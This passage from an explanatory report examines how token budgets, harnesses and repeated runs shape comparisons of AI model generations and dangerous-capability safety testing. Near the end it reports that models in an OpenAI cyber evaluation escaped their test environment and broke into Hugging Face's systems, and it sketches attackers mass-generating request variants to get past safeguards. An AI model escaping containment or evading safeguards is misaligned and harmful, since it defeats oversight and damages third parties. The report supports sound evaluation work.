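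The hardest objection is that nobody would pay for the right-hand end of the curve. One answer is to subtract the cost from the score, which METR calls an expenditure-adjusted score. Suppose a user would give up one point of score to save 16,000 tokens. The adjusted scores in the worked example are then:

| Tokens per task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 39 | 35 |
| 64,000 | 40 | 48 |
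| 256,000 | 29 | 45 |

Both models are worth most to this user at 64,000 tokens, where the new one leads by 8 points. Its lead is 16 points at 256,000 tokens, but this user wouldn't pay for that many tokens.

Another answer is that expensive results help predict what will soon be cheap. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, suggest that capabilities costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That 10,000-fold fall would be much larger than the roughly 200-fold difference in cost between o1-pro and o4-mini at similar ARC-AGI-1 scores. But even a 200-fold fall would bring a $1,000 task down to $5, so the expensive end of the curve is still useful for forecasting.

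METR also describes a natural place to stop, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. The measure stops working once agents beat people at every budget.

### What else has to stay the same

The ARC-AGI-3 scores discussed earlier, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, are not a fair comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that they came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that runs the model and controls what it can read at each step.

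GPT-5.6 Sol played in ARC Prize's standard harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the thinking behind them. Astra's 99.9% came from a "Provider Adapter" harness, which keeps the reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra in both:

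| Effort level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at max effort. In this test, the way the software handled the history mattered more than the effort level. Changing it also helped the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, OpenAI raised that model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and summarising the history, while using about a sixth of the output tokens.

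In the standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models, which is still a very large jump. The earlier argument about emergence used the published scores, which implied that errors per step fell about 2,500-fold. The like-for-like scores imply a fall of only about 5.5-fold, so an ordinary improvement that compounds over many steps could explain much more of the jump than it first seemed. This calculation is rough, because ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how few moves a model makes.

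A shared harness gives every model the same conditions, but it can handicap a model trained under different ones. OpenAI, for example, trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept. The developer's own harness comes closer to showing the model at its best. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both. Either harness works for comparing generations, provided both models use the same one.

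The same applies to tools and feedback. Feedback made a large difference on some of AISI's tests, so comparing two models means little if only one of them gets feedback.

An open model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 through 15 providers, and The Decoder reports GPQA Diamond scores of around 80% on some and below 40% on others. The causes included truncated responses and lower token limits than the providers advertised. Differences in prompts seem to matter less. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for a gpt-oss model, the model's average GPQA Diamond score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

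### Runs that hit a limit

When a limit stops a run, the tester learns only that the model hadn't solved the task by then. Statisticians call this a censored observation. The same thing happens when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical study, and researchers know only the patient's minimum survival time.

Leaving out censored runs makes a model appear to need fewer tokens than it does. Suppose five runs each have a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed after 2, 4 and 6 million, and the limit stops the other two. The successful runs average 4 million tokens, but this average leaves out the two longest runs. The median of all five is 6 million, and it stays the same however many tokens the stopped runs would have used.

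Censored runs also limit what a larger budget could add. These are the outcomes in AISI's runs with feedback, averaged over its six models:

| Test | Solved | Gave up, repeating an answer | Ran out of tokens | Possible score with more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 65.8–79.0% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 64.7–69.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 49.5–53.7% |
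| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 68.7–69.0% |

The last column assumes that only the runs that ran out of tokens could still succeed. Under that assumption, more tokens alone could add almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on Terminal-Bench have more room to improve, but they were rising by only about 9 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, reaching 79% would take about 300 million tokens per run.

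These ranges can settle a comparison or leave it open. If an old model solves 45% of tasks and runs out of tokens on another 5%, more tokens can't raise its score above 50%, so a new model that scores 61% would still be ahead. If the old model ran out on 20%, it could reach 65%, and the tester can't yet tell which model would score higher with enough tokens, only that the new one is ahead at the tested budget.

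### How many runs are enough?

Two runs of the same model rarely give the same score, so a small difference between models needs many runs to confirm. For two models on the same $m$ tasks, the number of runs per task that each model needs is roughly

$$r\approx\frac{16\,v}{m\,d^2}$$

where $d$ is the true difference, as a fraction, and $v$ measures how unpredictable the tasks are. A task that a model always solves or always fails adds nothing to $v$, while one it solves half the time counts as 0.25. With this many runs, the tester has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% standard. For 100 tasks and $v=0.1$, the numbers are:

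| True difference | Runs per task, for each model |
|---|---|
| 16 points | 1 |
| 8 points | 3 |
| 4 points | 10 |
| 2 points | 40 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. In the worked example, one run per task would probably be enough to confirm the new model's 16-point lead at the largest budget, but confirming the old model's 4-point lead at the smallest budget would take ten runs per task.

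Running each task more times only shows which model is better on those tasks. To conclude that one model is better at tasks of this kind, the tester also needs enough tasks. Suppose the gap between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 40 points. With 100 tasks, the average gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, however many times the tester repeats them.

ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so the differences between Astra's Provider Adapter scores, which range from 96.7% to 99.9%, are weak evidence about which effort level is best.

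### What the main testers publish

The best-known independent testers now disclose much of this information, but their scores answer different questions:

| Tester | Limit on each model | Published with the score | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | $10,000 per run, under its policy | Cost at each effort level, at retail prices | Equal spending |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | 1 million tokens per problem | Prompt, limits and some full logs | Equal spending, at one budget |
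| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | Varies by benchmark | Highest score across settings | Each model at its best |
| METR, time horizons | High enough for scores to level off | Range of uncertainty | Each model at its best |
| Artificial Analysis | Varies by model and test | Cost, time and output tokens per task | Each model at a named setting |

ARC Prize comes closest to publishing curves. Its leaderboard plots score against cost per task, with a line joining each model's results at different effort levels. Unfinished tasks count as wrong. In its testing policy, ARC Prize commits to disclosing when it leaves out an effort level and why, and its public configuration files give each model's token limits. The policy also limits the cost of any run on the non-public tasks to $10,000, but the Astra runs above all cost more than that.

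According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI tells the model in the prompt that input and output tokens both count toward its budget, that it must answer in its next message once it reaches 660,000 tokens, and that the conversation ends at 1 million. This reduces the number of runs that end without an answer, but leaves much of the last third of the budget unused. Epoch AI publishes logs with token counts and every exchange with the model, though for FrontierMath these cover only the public problems.

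Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses each model's best setting on each benchmark. A model's index value can therefore combine results from several effort levels and hosting companies, so it doesn't match what a user would get from any single setting.

METR's measure is well defined only if a model's scores level off, according to its July review. Its estimates also have wide margins of error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61 hours. With ranges this wide, two generations would have to differ greatly for the measure to show a clear difference.

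Artificial Analysis gives the most detail on cost. In June 2026, it added average cost, time and output tokens per task for every model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At first it divided each total by the number of tasks. It now gives more weight to tests that count more in its index, as Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* explains for cost, so figures from June and November aren't directly comparable.

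Artificial Analysis doesn't give all models the same budget. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each reasoning model gets the highest output cap its developer allows, while other models get 16,384 tokens. Agents get between 50 and 1,000 turns, depending on the test, and the number of attempts per task varies from one to five.

### A reporting checklist

A published comparison of two generations should state:

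- whether it compares the models at equal spending, at their best or by default
- the exact models, effort levels, hosting company and test dates
- every limit on tokens, turns, time and money, and whether the models knew about them
- both models' scores at three or more shared budgets
- tokens used, with resent input listed separately, along with cost at dated prices and time taken
- how many runs succeeded, gave a wrong answer, hit each limit, refused or failed for technical reasons
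- the number of tasks and runs per task, with a margin of error for the difference
- the harness, tools, feedback, handling of long histories and rule for choosing which answer counts

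## At what budget should dangerous capabilities be tested?

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. The test's budget should be at least as large as the likely attackers could afford, and the published results should include that budget. Google DeepMind did not include it in its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example.

Leading developers have safety frameworks built around capability thresholds, levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and call for new protective measures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that the case for a model's safety often depends on the premises that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it doesn't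 show in tests, and that testers will see early signs of a dangerous capability before it arrives. Both premises can be false if the tests use too small a thinking-token budget.

In AISI's cyber tests, one recent model had an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. If a framework set its threshold at one hour, the model would be below it with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one.

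### What the published documents specify

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in tests, but the passage doesn't say how much inference compute (also called test-time compute) is appropriate. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. The margin between the alert threshold and the critical level could make up for a test budget that is somewhat too small, but outsiders can't judge whether it does without knowing the budget.

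Google DeepMind's framework calls for conservative tests because other people may work much harder than the company's testers to bring out a model's abilities. AI research abilities are an exception, because the company doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to bring them out.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports such tests, which focused on Deep Think, a mode that uses extra compute on hard problems. The model reached no critical level. In cyber, where it had passed the alert threshold, the company tested it with and without Deep Think. When the cost of the extra compute was taken into account, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think, and even "at high levels of inference" it seemed no more capable. The card gives no token or dollar figure, so "high" could mean $100 or $100,000 per task.

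Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific about the resources behind a threat. Three of its thresholds give some idea of the budget that matters:

| What the model could do | Resources in the definition |
|---|---|
| Help make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training, no sum given |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds | A team with, for example, "millions of dollars available" |
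| Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers | Competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five |

None of these definitions sets a budget for the test itself. Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A test can also limit people's time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a biology exercise that gave participants 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model hadn't crossed the second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what score would have changed the decision.

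A team with millions of dollars could work for months, so a 16-hour test shows only part of what it might achieve. More time might not help much, though. Anthropic found that the model relied on barely relevant papers and overestimated how new its ideas were, and the time limit didn't obviously cause either fault.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out what the AI Act requires of the most advanced models. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that the Code requires developers to account for inference compute. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. The same paper reports that these evaluators often get limited access and little time. Long runs are hard to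 fit into a short testing window, even when evaluators can afford them.

### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

In February 2026, Google released an upgraded Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, but Google published no safety results with the release. An earlier version, for Gemini 2.5, came with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

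Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the safety document and argued that companies that publish nothing shouldn't escape the criticism more open companies receive. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google held that its framework didn't require new tests for the upgrade, but said it had run some anyway and would publish the results soon. The results appeared in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released shortly afterwards.

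OpenAI's Noam Brown replied to critics that Deep Think itself wasn't the main risk, because anyone willing to build the software and pay for more compute could already get capabilities far beyond it. Most safety frameworks date from around 2023, before extra test-time compute made much difference. Brown suggested that developers should instead estimate what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of compute and very good software around it. If they had done this for Gemini 3 Pro, releasing Deep Think would probably have changed little.

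Mowshowitz answered that someone still had to run the tests. If outsiders could already build something as good as Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with software of that quality when the model came out. If they couldn't, Deep Think was a real advance and needed its own tests. He also pointed out that much of the difficulty is working out how to spend $1,000 usefully on one question. A product that does this at the press of a button gives more people access to the capability.

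The upgraded Deep Think turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, not on Gemini 3 Pro with more compute, as people had assumed. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that the new model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.96 per puzzle, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. So the new model at its ordinary setting gained 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think. Outsiders who spent more on Gemini 3 Pro might never have got close to Deep Think's 84.6%.

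Brown's general point doesn't depend on this case, and he has since called for preparedness frameworks that account for realistic heavy use. But the case shows why a developer can't assume that a high score comes only from extra compute. Outsiders couldn't check this until Google said which model the mode used.

### When test-time compute replaces training

Ord raises a similar problem for laws that use training compute to determine which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and California's SB 53 at $10^{26}$. A model trained with less could still be dangerous if its user ran it with enough compute.

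Ord cites an estimate that ten times more test-time compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times more training compute. In his example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations performs like one trained with $10^{27}$ when it gets 10,000 times more test-time compute. That 1,000-fold difference in training compute is around the middle of the estimated range. At the low end, the same four tenfold increases in test-time compute would match only $3^4=81$ times more training compute, so the model would perform like one trained with about $8\times10^{25}$ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The gains may also stop earlier, since Ord notes that they often level off after a few tenfold increases.

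Someone who wants help with a handful of dangerous tasks could pay for 10,000 times more compute on those tasks, even though nobody could afford that much for every request to a popular service. Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on capability tests that assume large budgets.

### Measuring, projecting or finding the plateau

The most direct approach is to test at several budgets. AISI now does this, with very large budgets for the hardest tasks, and reports which tasks a model can solve at each one. This can distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens, but it can't show what a model could do beyond the largest budget. Testers are also short of time and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some get far less time with models before release than they used to, while compute costs are rising sharply.

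A cheaper option is to run small tests and project the results to larger budgets, which AISI is also working on. Suppose a tester runs a model once on each of 100 cyber tasks at three budgets. It solves 20% of them with 100,000 tokens per task, 32% with 1 million and 44% with 10 million. The framework's threshold is 60%, and the tester thinks an attacker could afford 1 billion tokens. If the line stays straight, the score at a budget of $B$ tokens is

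$$S(B)=44+12\log_{10}\left(\frac{B}{10\text{ million}}\right)$$

The forecast depends heavily on what happens after the last measurement:

| Beyond 10 million tokens | Score at 100 million | Score at 1 billion | Budget needed for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase adds 12 points | 56% | 68% | About 215 million tokens |
| Each adds half as much as the one before | 50% | 53% | None, as the score never passes 56% |
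| The score stays flat | 44% | 44% | None |

The model is therefore over the threshold if the line stays straight and under it if the curve flattens. The three measurements aren't enough to tell which will happen. If the tasks are as unpredictable as those in the earlier table of run counts, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the straight-line forecast for 1 billion tokens has a margin of about 14 points, which gives a range of 54% to 82%.

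The tester would compare the two measured gains, both 12 points, to see whether the curve has begun to flatten. The difference between them has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true second gain could be half the first. With ten runs per task, the margin falls to about 5 points, which would often be enough to detect a drop of that size.

Testing at the three smaller budgets still uses far fewer tokens. One run per task at all three uses at most 1.1 billion, while one run per task at the full budget could use 100 billion. A projection is most useful for deciding whether the full-budget test is necessary. If the whole forecast range were below the 60% threshold, the tester could reasonably skip that test. Here the range includes the threshold, so the tester should do longer runs, at least on the tasks that the model hasn't solved.

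The third proposal is to look for the budget beyond which the model solves no new tasks. AISI calls this the "minimum informative budget" and is working on ways to find it. If the plateau is real, the result also holds for attackers with larger budgets. But results can also level off for other reasons. The model may have solved every task in the set, or the software may have let it repeat one answer until the run ended, as happened in most of AISI's runs without feedback. Some of AISI's cyber tasks also needed more than 10 million tokens, so a tester who saw no progress between 5 and 10 million might have stopped too soon. Newer models tend to make better use of large budgets, so a plateau found for one model can't safely be assumed for the next.

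### Whose budget should a test assume?

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes these tests as measuring what a model can enable "a particular actor" to do. A teenager and a state-backed laboratory, for example, have very different budgets.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a run of 1 billion tokens costs $9,600 if 95% of the tokens are input, ignoring discounts for cached text. Few amateurs would pay that for one attempt at a task, but a team with $1 million could pay for about 100 attempts. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the team would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. With the same odds, a tester who made five attempts would have a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

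One argument for more modest budgets is that an attacker could spend the money on something else. If a criminal could hire a skilled person to do a job for $5,000, a model that needs $9,600 to do it adds little danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) considers how far a model lowers the cost of a cyberattack, which is a reason to count the cost of compute. A developer that ignored cost might restrict a model over a capability that no attacker would pay to use.

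Testing with large budgets can also be dangerous, because it gives capable agents more time to act. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI didn't attribute the incident to the size of the budget, but longer runs make secure test environments more important.

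The best argument for assuming a rich attacker is that the thresholds are often defined that way. A test of Anthropic's second biology threshold should reflect what a team with millions of dollars could do, while the first concerns people with much less money. The threshold for replacing research staff implies an even larger budget. Suppose a researcher costs $500,000 a year, and "within a factor of five" means the AI may cost up to $2.5 million. At the prices above, that buys about 260 billion tokens a year, or roughly 700 million a day. A test with 10 million tokens per task would provide little evidence about whether a model could do that job.

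In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026), Cerruti argues that testers should consider what an attack is worth to the attacker, because a large enough payoff justifies heavy spending. He proposes that each safety claim state the conditions under which it holds, including the attacker's budget and methods. He also applies this to a model's safeguards, since an attacker can use other models to write many versions of a forbidden request. Suppose one version in 10,000 gets past the safeguards and each costs a cent to try. An attacker who spends $100 on 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless the company notices and blocks the account. A safety test of only 100 versions would have a 99% chance of missing the weakness.

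Any budget set in dollars goes out of date as prices fall. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50 per million tokens. Its successor is cheaper, so the same $9,600 buys 25% more tokens. On the straight line in the example above, the extra tokens add only about one point to the score. A 200-fold fall in price, like the one from o1-pro to o4-mini, would add about 28 points.

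A company that keeps control of its model can repeat the test as prices fall, though Google DeepMind's conditions for reassessing a later version concern that version's capabilities, not its price. Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't take them back, so its tests need to allow for what attackers will be able to afford years later.
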